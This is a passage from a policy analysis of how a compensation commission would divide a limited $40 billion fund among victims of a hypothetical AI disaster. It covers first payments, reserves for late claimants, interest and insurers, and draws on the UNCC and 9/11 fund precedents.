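The commission could correct this cheaply by giving bereaved families a first payment of $50,000. This would cost an extra $400 million, and everyone would receive 14.4 percent of their remaining losses instead of 14.6 percent. Each bereaved family would receive about $115,000 in total, while the average payment to a government would fall by only about $4.5 million. People with very severe injuries should get a larger first payment for the same reason.

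Paying individuals in full is the most generous approach for victims, but the payout depends heavily on whether the claimant counts as a person or a firm. If the market trader had registered her stall as a company, she would receive $171 for the same $2,000 of fish. If every claimant received a first payment, she would get $2,000 either way.

Governments would write these rules and might not want to be paid last. They have less to lose than it appears, because a country with average losses of every kind would receive $1 billion in total under all three methods, and only the division between its people, firms and treasury would change. But a country whose losses were mostly damage to public systems would receive less if governments were paid last, and it might reasonably argue that hospitals serve victims too.

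### Keeping money for people who claim late

Some victims of the AI disaster, such as patients whose cancer screenings were cancelled, will not know about their injuries when claims open. If the commission had distributed all $40 billion by the time they found out, they would get nothing.

The VCF checked its forecasts every year but still recognized its shortage late. If the commission's estimate of $200 billion were too low by the same proportion, valid losses would reach about $329 billion, and paying everyone the same percentage would cover 12 percent of each loss instead of 20 percent.

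The commission could still safely make the first payments of up to $10,000 immediately. Even if every group of claims grew by 64 percent, those payments would cost about $20.7 billion, leaving enough to pay 6 percent of the remaining losses, so the commission could pay that 6 percent early too. For the losses already known, the two payments would cost about $24 billion and leave $16 billion in reserve. The commission could release more as the number of late claims became clearer, and divide whatever was left after the filing deadline.

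The reserve has a real drawback, because a government waiting to rebuild a power station needs its money now. But the commission can pay a government more later, while it could hardly recover money from people it had overpaid.

### Interest for those who wait

The UNCC never paid claimants the interest that its Governing Council had promised them. According to the UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors on the implementation of its recommendations* (2005), the UNCC's staff pointed out that claimants could not force the Council to act and that the UN's immunity protected it from lawsuits.

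The order of payment mattered much more because no interest was paid. Discounted at 3 percent a year, a dollar lost in August 1990 was worth about 74 cents if repaid in September 2000, but only about 40 cents if repaid in January 2022.

In the AI example, the commission should invest the money it holds back in safe bonds and add the earnings to later payments. If it held $27.4 billion for two years at 3 percent, it would earn about $1.7 billion, enough to protect the people still waiting from losing value through the delay. Promising interest to everyone would not solve this problem, because it would increase the claims without adding money.

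### Insurers that have already paid victims

An insurer that pays a customer can usually take over the customer's claim against whoever caused the loss. The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) reports that insurers and export-credit agencies sought $6.1 billion from it and won $311 million, about 5 percent. This had little effect on other claimants' awards, but insurers could take a much larger share of the compensation after an AI disaster.

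Suppose insurers had covered $35 billion of the firms' $75 billion of losses. With pro-rata payment, the insurers would receive $7 billion of the $40 billion. If the commission paid insurers last, all $40 billion would go toward the $165 billion of uninsured losses, and those claimants would receive about 24 cents on the dollar instead of 20.

A bakery that lost $100,000 and received $80,000 from its insurer would claim only the remaining $20,000 and get about $4,800. An uninsured bakery with the same loss would get about $24,200. The insured bakery would still be far better off, as it should be after paying for insurance.

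Insurers would object that they could charge lower premiums if they knew they could recover their money. This is a good reason to let them recover from a developer that can pay everyone, but a weaker reason to let them compete with uninsured victims for $40 billion, since they charged premiums to take on this risk. Putting insurers last would not benefit the developer, which would lose the $40 billion anyway. The insurers could keep their claims and collect from any later levy once the uninsured victims had been paid.
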